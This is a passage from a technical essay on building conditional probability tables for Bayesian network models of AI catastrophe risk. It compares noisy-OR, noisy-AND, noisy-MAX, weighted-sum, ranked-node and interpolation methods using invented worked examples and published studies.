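If that assumption is false, the headline figure may still be right. If the modeller removes monitoring as a parent in the earlier three-node example, the correct entry for a misaligned system is the weighted average of its two rows, 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 3% = 8.1%. The entry for no misaligned system becomes 0.475%, and the total is still 2%. But the modeller can no longer use the model to estimate what better monitoring would achieve, and the total stays right only if the expert does this averaging correctly in their head.

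A parent's average influence is also an unreliable guide to whether it matters. In the same example, failed monitoring adds 17 percentage points to the risk when there is a misaligned system and less than one when there is not. An expert thinking about the more common case, with no misaligned system, might advise dropping the monitoring variable.

Merging states shortens a table in a similar way. Five parents with three states each need 243 rows, but only 32 if the modeller reduces each parent to two states. This assumes the merged states have the same effect on the child. Otherwise, the new entry is an average that depends on how common each old state is. For AI, this average can go out of date quickly. If a "high capability" state covers both today's systems and much stronger future ones, the correct entry for that state will change as the stronger systems become common, even if nothing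 else changes.

Merging parents can also remove impossible rows. In the earlier example, one parent with three states (unrestrained racing, strictly enforced treaty, neither) leaves out the combination of the first two.

Drury and colleagues measured how much error several ways of asking fewer questions introduced, using a table they could check. It comes from their heart disease network and gives the probability of anxiety for 24 combinations of sex, depression, high blood pressure and sleep duration. The table below shows the average error per row, which is their reported total divided by 24.

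| Structure | Numbers needed | Average error per row, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 24 | 0 |
| Depression dropped | 12 | 2.7 |
| High blood pressure and long sleep joined by an "and" rule | 8 | 2.1 |
| All four parents sent through two intermediate nodes | 14 | 1.5 |
| All four parents joined by a single rule | 2 | 5.3 |

The "and" rule needed fewer numbers than dropping a parent and was also more accurate. Sleep duration has three states, so the rule merged the two shorter ranges into one. Dropping depression reduced accuracy less than dropping any other parent, though it is not an obvious choice for a table about anxiety. Drury and colleagues suggest asking experts which parents matter least, but here the experts might well have named a different one.

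All these errors are best cases, because the researchers picked each structure and its numbers by comparing them with the full table, which nobody has for an AI catastrophe. They also gave every row equal weight and measured errors in percentage points. A two-point error is modest when a row's probability is 30%, but it could triple a probability of 1%.

### SaferAI's rules for building scenarios

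In December 2025, the AI risk organisation SaferAI published rules for deciding how finely to divide a risk. The method, by Murray and colleagues, multiplies how often a harmful sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the size of the harm. For deliberate misuse, they split the first quantity into the number of people who might try and the number of attempts each makes. AI could affect these differently, by attracting more people or by letting each one work faster.

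They divide the probability of success most finely. Like engineers who use fault trees, they start from the harm and work backwards to the events that are necessary or sufficient for it. They generally keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the steps cover all the ways in which AI might matter. They avoid a split, or leave a step out, in four situations:

- The step would introduce a dependency, because its outcome would decide which later steps apply.
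- The scenario can succeed without the step.
- The ways in which the step can fail repeat those of an earlier step.
- Choosing specific parts would cause more error than asking about the whole. This is typical when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it does so.

The first rule limits the number of questions. If the second of six steps decided between two routes, each of the four later steps would need two probabilities, and the model would need ten numbers instead of six. The next two rules prevent the product from coming out too low. If a modeller treats an optional step with a 60% probability as necessary, the product will be 40% too low.

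Murray and colleagues are open about the trade-off between detail and accuracy. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, show where a safeguard would help most, and are easier to match with tests of what AI systems can do. But an expert asked about a whole stage can draw on a general sense of how often it succeeds, by whatever route. A detailed model includes only the routes that someone thought to write down. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, so that their combined answers describe no coherent scenario. More steps also take more of the experts' time. (Whether splitting a question pushes the answers up or down is a separate problem.)

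The model combines the steps with three kinds of gate, which are rules for calculating an event's probability from its parts. An event with four yes/no parts would need 16 rows in a full conditional probability table, but an AND or OR gate needs only four numbers. The table shows how the gates work for two steps with probabilities of 40% and 30%.

| Gate | When it applies | Calculation | Result |
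|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Every step must succeed | 0.4 × 0.3 | 12% |
| OR | Any one step is enough, and the actor can try them all | 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) | 58% |
| CHOICE | Any one step is enough, but choosing one rules out the others | 0.4 or 0.3, depending on the choice | 30% to 40% |

Murray and colleagues describe the CHOICE gate only in words. To get a single figure from it, a modeller also needs the probability that the actor chooses each option. If both options are equally likely, the result is 35%. Their printed formula for the AND gate mistakenly counts a missing step as a certain success. Their formula for a whole path multiplies the probabilities of all its steps and gives the intended answer.

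An OR gate combines routes as if they were independent, so it overstates the chance of success when they share a step. Suppose both routes in the table begin with the same step, which has a 50% chance of success. Applying the OR gate after that step correctly gives 0.5 × 58% = 29%. Working out each route separately (20% and 15%) and then combining them gives 32%, because this counts the shared step as two independent chances. Murray and colleagues avoid this by calculating shared steps directly. They can also add a common cause of several steps, such as the actor's skill, to the network as a parent of each step, but this adds rows to the steps' probability tables.

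For simplicity, they set the leak (the probability that the event happens when none of the listed causes is present) to zero in both the AND and the OR gate. They acknowledge that unlisted routes exist, so if the other numbers are right, their totals are too low for the same reason as Carlsmith's.

They also leave out the link between the number of people who try and the chance of success, although they expect more attempts when success is more likely. Suppose two situations are equally likely, one with 10 attempts a year and a 10% success rate, and the other with 30 attempts a year and a 30% success rate. The average is five successes a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives four.

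## Noisy-OR and noisy-AND: one number per cause

Regrouping parents shortens a table, but the expert still has to picture several causes acting at once. With noisy-OR, the expert considers one cause at a time, and a formula fills in every row that has two or more causes. For ten yes/no causes, the expert answers 11 questions instead of 1,024, but the modeller has to assume that the causes work separately, as the burglary and the earthquake do in the alarm example.

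### How noisy-OR builds a table

Noisy-OR describes an effect with several possible causes, any of which could be enough to produce it. If cause i is present, it produces the effect with probability p_i and is blocked with probability 1 − p_i. Causes are assumed to be blocked independently of one another. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present is blocked, and the probability of that is the product of their (1 − p_i) terms.

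The leak covers cases where the effect occurs without any listed cause, and it enters the formula as one more cause that is always there:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × product of (1 − p_i) over the causes present

Suppose a modeller lists three routes to an AI catastrophe and gives each a probability of ending in one if it is open (all the numbers are invented):

- Route A: an AI system has escaped its developers' control (10%).
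- Route B: a terrorist group has a pathogen designed with AI (20%).
- Route C: rival states have let AI systems decide when to launch weapons (30%).

With a leak of 2% and all three routes open, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 50.6%. Adding the four numbers gives 62%, which is too high because it counts cases where more than one route would have succeeded more than once. The expert answers four questions, and the formula gives the other four rows of the table. If every p_i were 100%, the formula would become an exact OR gate, and the effect would be certain whenever any cause was present.

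*Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) describes CPCS-BN, a large medical network in which every causal link is a noisy-OR with a leak. Marek Druzdzel's lecture slides, *Canonical Models*, give three conditions for using noisy-OR. Each parent must be able to produce the effect without the others, the mechanisms by which they do so must be independent, and any causes missing from the model must be independent of the listed ones.

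These conditions rule out some parents. *Parameter adjustment in Bayes networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (Díez 2013, originally from 1993) distinguishes causes from factors such as a patient's age, which alters the probability of a disease without producing it. A noisy-OR parent needs a state in which it has no effect, such as "no" for "an AI system has escaped". "Which country leads in AI" has no such state, so it cannot be a noisy-OR parent.

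The independence assumption covers only whether each open route succeeds or fails. The routes need not open independently. An arms race might well open A and C together, and the modeller can show that with arrows higher up in the network.

### Two readings of the same question

An expert who answers "10%" for route A could mean the probability of a catastrophe from any source when A is the only listed route open, which includes the 2% leak. The expert could also mean the probability that the escaped system itself causes a catastrophe, which excludes the leak.

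The formula above needs the answer without the leak, which is Díez's reading. The decision analyst Max Henrion used the answer that includes it, in a paper from 1987, Henrion (2013), *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*. His formula therefore takes the leak out of each answer before combining them:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × product of (1 − p_i) / (1 − leak) over the causes present

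| Routes open | Henrion's reading | Díez's reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| A | 10% | 11.8% |
| B | 20% | 21.6% |
| C | 30% | 31.4% |
| A and B | 26.5% | 29.4% |
| A and C | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| B and C | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| A, B and C | 47.5% | 50.6% |

The two formulas are equivalent when each is used with the kind of answer it is meant for. Putting one kind of answer into the other formula causes an error of at most about three percentage points here, but the error grows with the number of causes, because Díez's formula counts the leak again for every answer that already contains it. With ten routes, all open, an answer of 5% for each and a leak of 4%, Henrion's formula gives 13.5% and Díez's gives 42.5%.

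The wording of the question has to settle which reading the expert uses. In Druzdzel's version of Henrion's question, all other modelled causes are absent. In his version of Díez's question, all other modelled and unmodelled causes are absent. Two questions for route A could read:

- Henrion: "Route A is open, and routes B and C are closed. How likely is a catastrophe from any source, including sources that are not on our list?"
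- Díez: "Route A is open, routes B and C are closed, and nothing outside our list can cause a catastrophe. How likely is one?"

A loose question such as "How likely is a catastrophe if only route A is open?" leaves the choice of reading to the expert, and experts may choose differently. Under Henrion's reading, no answer can be lower than the leak, so an expert who gives 1% for a route and 2% for the leak has either made a mistake or is using Díez's reading.

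Henrion's question matches what records would show, since a record of cases with only one known cause also includes cases where unknown causes were present. Díez's question requires the expert to imagine a world without unlisted dangers, which is odd, but it keeps attention on a single mechanism. For AI routes, which have no such records, it is probably easier to get Díez's number by asking for the probability that the route itself causes the catastrophe.

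### Noisy-AND

Noisy-AND models effects that need several conditions to hold at once. Druzdzel derives it from noisy-OR by swapping "yes" and "no" throughout, so that a missing condition acts as a cause of the effect not happening. Each missing condition prevents the effect unless something makes up for its absence, which happens with probability b_i. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) calls b_i an activation probability, since an absent condition may still behave as though it were present. The effect occurs only if something makes up for every missing condition, so its probability is the product of the b_i for the missing conditions.

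Noisy-AND has its own version of the leak. Even when every listed condition holds, some unlisted condition may be missing, so the modeller multiplies the result by t, the probability of the effect when all the listed conditions hold:

P(effect) = t × product of b_i over the conditions missing

A modeller can also split t into separate probabilities that each condition makes its required contribution. The AND gate that Murray and colleagues use does this but has no b_i terms, so the effect cannot occur if any condition is missing. Only one row then gives the effect a nonzero probability, so one question is enough to fill the table.

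The earlier three-node example, in which a misaligned system (M) and failed monitoring (F) are the parents of catastrophe, is a good test of both formulas. For noisy-AND, the expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% with both parents present, 3% with M but not F, and 1% with F but not M. Dividing the 3% and the 1% by 20% gives b = 15% for a missing F and 5% for a missing M. For noisy-OR, the expert gives the same 3% and 1%, but estimates the probability with neither parent present (0.25%) instead of with both. The table uses Henrion's version of noisy-OR because the probability in each row includes every source of catastrophe.

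| M | F | Original table | Noisy-AND | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 20% | 20% | 3.7% |
| yes | no | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| no | yes | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| no | no | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| Overall probability | | 2% | 1.94% | 1.02% |

Noisy-OR halves the overall risk because it assumes each cause can produce the outcome on its own, whereas a monitoring failure leads to deaths only when something dangerous is happening at the same time. The two formulas also differ in which rows of the table the expert estimates. With noisy-OR, the expert estimates rows where at most one thing has gone wrong, and the formula calculates the worse ones. With noisy-AND, the expert estimates rows where nearly everything has gone wrong, and the formula calculates the milder ones. When most of the risk is in the worst rows, it seems better to have an expert estimate those directly.

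### Graded effects and noisy-MAX

Noisy-MAX extends noisy-OR to effects that come in degrees. Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, possibly none, and the final level is the highest that any cause produced. The probability that the effect stays at or below a given level is therefore the product of the probabilities that each cause present, acting alone, would produce no more than that level. The table shows invented figures for two causes and no leak.

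| Harm | AI-assisted cyberattack alone | AI-designed pathogen alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Severe | 20% | 35% | 43.5% |
| Catastrophic | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

Harm stays below "severe" with probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, and at "severe" or below with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The probability of "severe" is therefore 85.5% − 42% = 43.5%, and the probability of "catastrophic" is the remaining 14.5%.

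Díez counts the numbers needed for each link by multiplying the number of levels above "absent" that the cause can reach by the number that the effect can reach. If three parents and a child all have three states, the links need 12 numbers and a leak adds two, compared with 54 for the full table. With five parents, the model needs 22 numbers including the leak, compared with 486 for the full table.

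Noisy-MAX assumes that any number of severe harms together are still only severe. Henrion acknowledges this in his orchard model, where three disorders that each cause moderate damage still cause only moderate damage together. This is a strong assumption for society. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals during an epidemic could turn two severe events into a catastrophe, but noisy-MAX adds no probability of catastrophe for the combination.

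### How well the formulas match full tables

Henrion made one of the earliest comparisons of noisy-OR with direct judgement while building a network of about 30 variables to diagnose root damage in apple trees. Trees that keep growing late in the season are more exposed to cold, and a warm autumn, late pruning and late fertilising all encourage late growth. A plant pathologist with ten years' experience of advising orchard owners first estimated the probability of late growth for all eight combinations of these causes. Henrion then rebuilt the table from four of the estimates: 10% with none of the causes, 60% with only a warm autumn, 80% with only late pruning and 80% with only late fertilising. For a warm autumn with late pruning, the pathologist had estimated 90% and noisy-OR gave 91%. Henrion judged the two tables almost identical for most purposes.

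For a symptom with three possible causes, two of them graded, five numbers replaced 18. The differences from the pathologist's own table had a maximum of 15 percentage points and a standard deviation of 6. For tissue damage with four levels, ten numbers replaced 54 (Díez's general count would be 15), and Henrion again found the results very similar to the direct answers.

This is encouraging, but the late-growth table was an easy test. When single causes give 60% or 80%, any pair of causes must give between 80% and 100%, unless adding a cause lowers the risk, so the formula can't be far off. In the misalignment example, the single causes gave 3% and 1%, and the pair could have given almost any probability. The pathologist also chose mostly from thirteen round values, so rounding accounts for some of the differences.

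Later experiments tested whether people give better numbers when they answer noisy-OR questions. *An Empirical Study of Probability Elicitation under Noisy-OR Assumption* (Zagorecki and Druzdzel, 2004) compared asking people for the full table, for Henrion's numbers and for Díez's. The noisy-OR questions gave more accurate results than the full table, and Díez's did better than Henrion's. But the study assumed that the true probabilities followed noisy-OR, so it shows that the questions are easier to answer well when the formula is right, but doesn't test whether the formula is right.

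Maaskant and Druzdzel, in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences* (2008), ran a similar test on a formula that mixes causes with influences that lower the risk. Twenty-four graduate students played a computer game with four switches and an outcome of success or failure. On each of 160 tries, the student chose a switch setting and the game drew the outcome from hidden probabilities that followed the formula. Afterwards each student filled in all 16 rows of the table and answered the shorter set of questions. Maaskant and Druzdzel measured how far both sets of answers were from the frequencies that student had seen, leaving out one student who seemed to have confused the two kinds of influence.

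The average distance was 0.238 for the formula and 0.257 for the full table. If the measure counts "success" and "failure" separately, as its definition suggests, these are errors of about 17 and 18 percentage points per row. The difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.14). Part of the error probably comes from unreliable frequencies rather than the students' judgement, because 160 tries over 16 rows is only ten per row. The students did no worse with the formula, which needs fewer questions, and the gap in questions grows quickly as parents are added. With ten parents, Maaskant and Druzdzel count 21 questions for the formula and 1,024 for the full table.

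In *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks* (2006, expanded in 2013), Zagorecki and Druzdzel examined how often real tables are close to noisy-MAX. They wrote a program to find the noisy-MAX table closest to a given one and ran it on three existing networks, which model patient monitoring, hail forecasting and liver disease. In two of the three, noisy-MAX fitted up to half of the tables surprisingly well, including both expert-provided tables and tables learned from data. The rest did not fit well, and a modeller who has no full table for a node cannot tell whether noisy-MAX would fit it.

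A poor fit in one table may do little damage to the whole network. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* compares a hand-built network of moderate size with a noisy-OR version of it. Such comparisons have generally found only a small loss of performance, although careless use of noisy-OR can leave a network's probabilities badly calibrated. Poor calibration matters more for AI risk than for medicine, because a diagnostic network works if it ranks the right disease first, even with the wrong probability, while the main output of a catastrophe model is the probability itself.

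### Causes that reinforce each other

Under noisy-OR, the probability of an effect when two causes are both present never exceeds the sum of its probabilities under each cause alone. The modeller can therefore test whether noisy-OR fits with one extra question, asking the expert for the probability given the two causes most likely to interact. If the answer exceeds the sum, noisy-OR is the wrong formula for that pair. In the three-node example, the sum is 4% and the expert's answer is 20%.

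Drury and colleagues judge the assumption of separate influences "usually too strong and rigid" to represent what experts believe about complex systems, and Das says that parents seldom act independently in the networks he is interested in. AI catastrophe models seem especially likely to violate this assumption, because capability, misalignment, poor monitoring and access to weapons are mostly conditions that a single disaster needs, and few of them would be dangerous alone.

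Noisy-OR also gives the wrong update when no catastrophe has happened, which is the situation today. If monitoring has been failing for years, the absence of a catastrophe is some evidence that no misaligned system exists, because such a system would have had the opportunity to cause one. In the original table, a year without catastrophe lowers the probability of a misaligned system from 20% to 16.8% if monitoring was failing, and to 19.6% if it was working. The noisy-OR table gives 19.6% in both cases, because under this formula the state of one cause never changes what you can infer about another from the absence of the effect.

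The most natural repair is to sort the conditions into routes, combine the conditions within each route with a noisy-AND, and combine the routes with a noisy-OR. This follows the advice of Drury and colleagues to keep interacting parents in one group. Three routes with three conditions each give nine parents and a table of 512 rows, but this model needs only 13 numbers. Each route needs one number for when all its conditions hold and one for each of the three conditions that might be missing, and the leak adds one more. The model still leaves out interactions between routes, such as an escaped AI system gaining control of automated weapons.

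For a few interactions of that kind, a modeller can use recursive noisy-OR, a method by Lemmer and Gossink that Das mentions as a way round the independence assumption for yes/no variables. The expert gives a direct answer for any combination that behaves unusually, and the formula uses it when calculating larger combinations. For three causes without a leak, the rule is:

1 − P(A, B, C) = [(1 − P(A, B)) × (1 − P(A, C)) × (1 − P(B, C))] / [(1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))]

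Here P(A, B) is the probability of the effect when A and B are present and C is not. If the expert gives no value for a pair, ordinary noisy-OR supplies it. With the three routes above and no leak, noisy-OR gives 28% for A and B, 37% for A and C, 44% for B and C, and 49.6% for all three. If the expert thinks that an escaped system and automated weapons are far more dangerous together, and raises that pair from 37% to 60%, the rule gives 1 − (0.72 × 0.40 × 0.56) / (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70) = 68% for all three.

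That repair took one extra question, and the number needed grows with the number of interactions the modeller suspects. Ten causes have 45 pairs, so asking about every pair would raise the number of questions from 11 to 56, and asking about every group of three would add another 120. Someone has to choose which pairs to ask about, and any interaction nobody thought of gets the default.

Druzdzel's slides suggest a looser method. The modeller first builds the network with these formulas, then exports it as full tables and corrects individual rows. Each correction takes one question, and the expert has a number to react to, though that number may pull their answer towards it.

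### Safeguards and hidden causes that several routes share

A safeguard that protects against several routes at once violates the independence assumption in the opposite direction. Suppose governments are equally likely to respond to an emergency well or badly. If they respond well, none of the three routes succeeds. If they respond badly, the routes succeed with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. The averages are 10%, 20% and 30%, as before, so an expert asked about one route at a time would give the same answers.

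With all three routes open, noisy-OR without a leak gives 49.6%. The true probability is only half of 1 − 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 40.4%, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. You could not learn about this dependence from the single-route questions.

The effect on the overall probability may still be small. If each route is open 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are open together in 2.8% of cases, and the overall probability is 5.9% with noisy-OR and 5.8% with the shared response. Overlap matters more when something opens several routes at once, or when the modeller uses the network to study the worst cases.

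Maaskant and Druzdzel's formula handles a shared safeguard by adding it as an inhibitor, a parent that can cancel the effect whatever produced it. If the inhibitor blocks the effect with probability d, the noisy-OR result is multiplied by 1 − d whenever the inhibitor is present:

P(effect) = [1 − (1 − leak) × product of (1 − p_i)] × (1 − d)

The expert cannot judge d when no cause of catastrophe is present, because the inhibitor then has nothing to prevent. Maaskant and Druzdzel therefore compare two answers about the same cause, with and without the inhibitor. If route C leads to catastrophe with probability 60% under a bad response and 15% under a good one, d is 1 − 15/60 = 75%. They expect answers to be more reliable for a strong cause than for a weak one. Each safeguard adds two questions, one for d and one for how likely the safeguard is to be in place. The expert must also give the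 route probabilities assuming the safeguard is absent, and so cannot simply reuse the earlier answers.

One value of d applies to every route, including the unlisted ones in the leak. Many AI safeguards work on only some routes. The power to shut down data centres would help against an escaped system but would do little about a pathogen that terrorists already have. For a safeguard like this, the modeller can group the routes it covers under an intermediate node and apply the inhibitor there, or ask for a separate d for each route. With two safeguards and three routes, the second option would take six values of d.

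The same overlap arises when routes share a hidden cause. Several militaries and AI developers might rely on the same underlying model, so one flaw would make both an escape and a mistaken launch more likely to end in disaster. If the modeller can name the shared cause, they can add it as a parent, as Murray and colleagues do with the attacker's skill. Each route then needs a probability with the flaw and one without it, so three routes take six numbers instead of three, plus one for the probability of the flaw.

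If nobody can name the cause, Murray and colleagues point to copulas, functions that set how often events occur together without changing each event's probability. They left copulas out of their cyberattack model for simplicity. To use one, an expert would also have to estimate how strongly the events are connected, which is hardly easier than estimating a row of the table.

Recursive noisy-OR can also handle moderate overlap. In the emergency example, the correct probabilities for the three pairs of routes are 26%, 34% and 38%. From these, the rule calculates 39.9% for all three routes together, close to the true 40.4%. It fails when the overlap is extreme. If three routes each have a 30% chance of success and always succeed or fail together, every pair also has a 30% chance, and the rule gives 0% for all three combined instead of 30%.

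### A leak that stands for everything else

A small leak, which describes no particular route, can account for most of the overall probability of catastrophe when the listed routes are rarely open. If each of the three routes is open 10% of the time, the overall probability is 7.8%, and the 2% leak contributes about a quarter of it. If each is open only 2% of the time, the total falls to 3.2%, and the leak contributes more than 60% of it.

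The leak is also the hardest number to judge. Someone estimating the leak for a disease can count patients who have it without any known cause. For an AI catastrophe, the expert has to put a probability on routes that nobody has thought of, or that the modeller thought of and left out to save time. The expert can list the routes the modeller left out, add up rough probabilities for them, and then guess only at the routes nobody has thought of. Each listed route adds one question, though it can be a quick one.

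Noisy-OR also applies the same leak to every row. This is valid if unlisted causes are independent of listed ones, which is Druzdzel's third condition, but that is doubtful for AI. Both listed and unlisted causes probably become more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. For example, a world with an escaped AI system probably has more unknown dangers than a world without one. A single leak would then make the probabilities too low in the rows for the most dangerous worlds and too high in the rows for the safest.

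The modeller can fix this by making the leak depend on a variable such as the general level of AI capability. With three capability levels, this requires three leaks instead of one, for example 0.5%, 2% and 10%. That means only two more questions, but it adds an arrow to the catastrophe node, and without the formula that arrow would triple the size of the table. If capability also changes how likely each route is to succeed, every p_i needs three values too.

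## Building tables from weights and a few anchor rows

Noisy-OR does not fit variables that have an effect in every state. For example, the commercial pressure on an AI developer may be low, medium or high, and even low pressure affects what the developer does. Noisy-OR also does not fit parents that push in opposite directions, as when regulation raises a developer's safety effort and commercial pressure lowers it. For nodes like these, modellers ask experts about a few rows of the table, called anchor rows, or ask how much weight to give each parent. A formula then fills in the other rows.

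### The weighted-sum algorithm

Das designed his algorithm to avoid questions about combinations that experts can't picture, such as a firm with very poor training and very high morale. It has four steps:

1. For each state of each parent, the expert names the states of the other parents that are most likely to go with it. Das calls the result a compatible configuration.
2. The expert gives the child's probabilities for each compatible configuration.
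3. The expert gives each parent a weight for its influence on the child. The weights add up to 1.
4. For every other row, the formula takes the configuration compatible with each parent's state and averages their probabilities using the weights.

With two parents, the formula is:

P(child | row) = w1 × P(child | configuration compatible with parent 1's state) + w2 × P(child | configuration compatible with parent 2's state)

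Suppose the child is the strength of a developer's safety effort, and its parents are commercial pressure (weight 0.6) and regulation (weight 0.4). The expert thinks high pressure usually goes with weak regulation, medium with moderate, and low with strict. The table shows the result, with invented numbers.

| Pressure | Regulation | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
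| high | weak | 70% | 25% | 5% | expert |
| high | moderate | 50% | 39% | 11% | formula |
| high | strict | 44% | 25% | 31% | formula |
| medium | weak | 40% | 46% | 14% | formula |
| medium | moderate | 20% | 60% | 20% | expert |
| medium | strict | 14% | 46% | 40% | formula |
| low | weak | 31% | 25% | 44% | formula |
| low | moderate | 11% | 39% | 50% | formula |
| low | strict | 5% | 25% | 70% | expert |

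The expert supplies one weight and two numbers for each of three anchor rows, seven numbers in total instead of 18. This is the best case, because the parents' states pair off. If every state of every parent had its own compatible configuration, the expert would have to fill in six anchor rows, for a total of 13 numbers including the weight. With five three-state parents, the expert supplies between 10 and 34 numbers, compared with 486 for the full table.

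The row with high pressure and strict regulation has two peaks, at low and high effort. Das gets the same shape for his firm with very high morale, very poor training and very poor management. When morale has half the weight, the firm's efficiency is very low with probability 40%, very high with probability 40%, and average with probability 3%. He considers this a fair picture of a confusing situation. The formula works as if one parent or the other decided the outcome alone. An expert might instead think that pressure and regulation would cancel out and effort would be medium. No choice of weights can express this, because medium effort stays at 25% in that row.

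A more serious limit for catastrophe models is that a calculated probability always lies between the anchor probabilities. Suppose an expert believes that developers strengthen oversight as their systems become more capable. The compatible configurations are then low capability with weak oversight (a 1% chance of disaster, say) and high capability with strong oversight (2%). For high capability with weak oversight, the formula gives a probability between 1% and 2%, though the expert might well say 20%. Most of the danger may come from the unusual combinations that Das avoids asking about.

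Full tables are rarely available, so Das doesn't test the algorithm against them. He argues instead that it mirrors how experts would estimate, by starting from the cases they know and adjusting. That makes the results plausible to the expert, but people who estimate this way can be systematically wrong.

### Ranked nodes

A ranked node has ordered states, and a short list of settings generates its table. Fenton, Neil and Caballero published the method in 2007, and *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each state becomes an equal slice of a scale from 0 to 1, so with three states, "low" runs from 0 to 1/3. A function combines the parents' positions on the scale into one number. The method then centres a normal curve on that number, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and takes the area under the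 curve over each slice as the probability of that state.

The modeller chooses the function, a weight for each parent, and the variance, which sets the width of the curve. A weighted mean suits cases where a strong parent can make up for a weak one. A weighted minimum suits cases where the weakest parent limits the result, as when a safety team needs both money and skilled staff. A weighted maximum suits cases where one strong parent is enough.

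In the safety example, high pressure is at the bottom of the scale because it lowers effort. The table below uses a standard deviation of 0.2 and places each parent at the midpoint of its slice, whereas the full method spreads each parent over its whole slice. The weighted mean for high pressure and strict regulation is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.43.

| High pressure, strict regulation | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
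|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Ranked nodes, weighted mean | 30% | 58% | 12% |
| Ranked nodes, plain minimum | 75% | 25% | under 1% |
| Ranked nodes, plain maximum | under 1% | 25% | 75% |

The probability of high effort ranges from under 1% to 75%, depending on the function. But when pressure is high and regulation is weak, all three versions of ranked nodes give the same distribution (75%, 25% and under 1%), which is close to the expert's anchor row. So a modeller who checks only rows where the parents agree can't tell which function is right.

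Ranked nodes need very few answers. For a node with five parents, the modeller chooses a function, five weights and a variance. But Blomaard and colleagues point out that experts have to find the weights and variance by trial and error, and few people have an intuition about variance. Laitila and Virtanen (2022) developed more systematic guidance in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks*. Because one variance applies to the whole table, an expert also can't express more confidence in some rows than in others.

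In *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*, Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2015) used ranked nodes to model harmful actions by operators, mostly in nuclear plants. They compared the network with existing estimates for 26 real events, including the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The network's predictions generally rose with the estimates, which fell within its 90% range, but they were too low where conditions did least to provoke an error and too high where conditions did most. Podofillini and colleagues called the method's response "stiff" when factors interact strongly.

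### Cain's method and its relatives

In the Cain calculator, a 2001 method for planning water and farming projects, the expert gives the probability of success with every parent in its best state, with every parent in its worst state, and with each parent in turn switched to its worst state while the others stay at their best. Suppose a strong safety effort depends on funding, skilled staff and support from the company's leaders. The expert gives 80% when all three are present, 5% when none is, 50% when only funding is missing, 35% when only staff are missing and 20% when only leadership support is missing.

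Each missing parent leaves a fixed share of the 75-point gap between the best and worst rows. The share is (50 − 5) / 75 = 0.6 without funding, 0.4 without staff and 0.2 without leadership support. If funding and staff are both missing, the shares multiply, which gives 5% + 75% × 0.6 × 0.4 = 23%. Five answers are enough to fill this table's eight rows, and 12 would fill the 1,024 rows of a table with ten yes/no parents.

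Apart from the worst row, which the expert gives directly, this is a noisy-AND formula with a 5% floor. It assumes that a missing parent reduces the probability above the floor by the same proportion whatever else is missing. A parent that changes the effect of the others is a modifying parent in Cain's method, and the modeller must ask a separate set of questions for each of its states.

*Elicitation Techniques for Bayesian Network Models* (Kemp-Benedict, 2008) describes two shorter methods. Both begin with a typical distribution for the child, such as 25% low, 50% medium and 25% high.

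For influence weights, the expert scores the most influential parent 10 and the others in proportion, then says how certain the child's state would be if all the parents were known. Suppose pressure scores 10, regulation scores 5, and the certainty is 60%. Pressure gets 40% of the weight, regulation gets 20%, and the typical distribution gets the other 40%. All of a parent's weight goes to the state it favours. With high pressure and strict regulation, the child's probabilities are 50% low, 20% medium and 30% high, so this method also produces two peaks.

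In the likelihood method, each parent state multiplies the typical probabilities. High pressure might triple the figure for low effort and divide the figure for high effort by three, while strict regulation does the reverse. Together they cancel out, leaving the typical distribution, as an expert who expects medium effort would want. If weak regulation pushes in the same direction as high pressure, the effects compound, and the probability of low effort is 81%, compared with 56% from pressure alone. Unlike the weighted sum, this method can make a combination worse than any of the cases the expert considered. Kemp-Benedict warns that both methods can produce unrealistic tables and advises the expert to test the result in the network and correct it.

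### Interpolating between corner rows

In functional interpolation, experts assess the corners of the table, which are the rows where every parent is in its best or worst state. In Podofillini and colleagues' example, the probability of an operator error depends on the quality of the controls (four levels) and the complexity of the task (three levels), so the table has 12 rows. The child has five states for the error probability, rising about tenfold at each step from 1 in 10,000 to 1. A scale like this could also suit AI catastrophe models, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters.

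The experts give four corner rows, and the modeller fits a normal curve to each. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), the centres of the curves are:

| Task complexity | Best controls | Good controls | Poor controls | Worst controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Normal | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Very high | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The experts give only the four corner values, and the others lie on straight lines between them. The widths of the curves vary in the same way, from 0.32 to 0.77, so the table can express more certainty in some places than in others. The worst controls lead to a very high error probability however simple the task, and the table captures this because the experts answered that row directly.

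The number of corners doubles with each added parent, as the number of rows does in a full table of yes/no parents. If all the parents have only two states, every row is a corner, so the method doesn't reduce the number of rows to elicit. Podofillini and colleagues also note that there is no check on the rows between the anchors.

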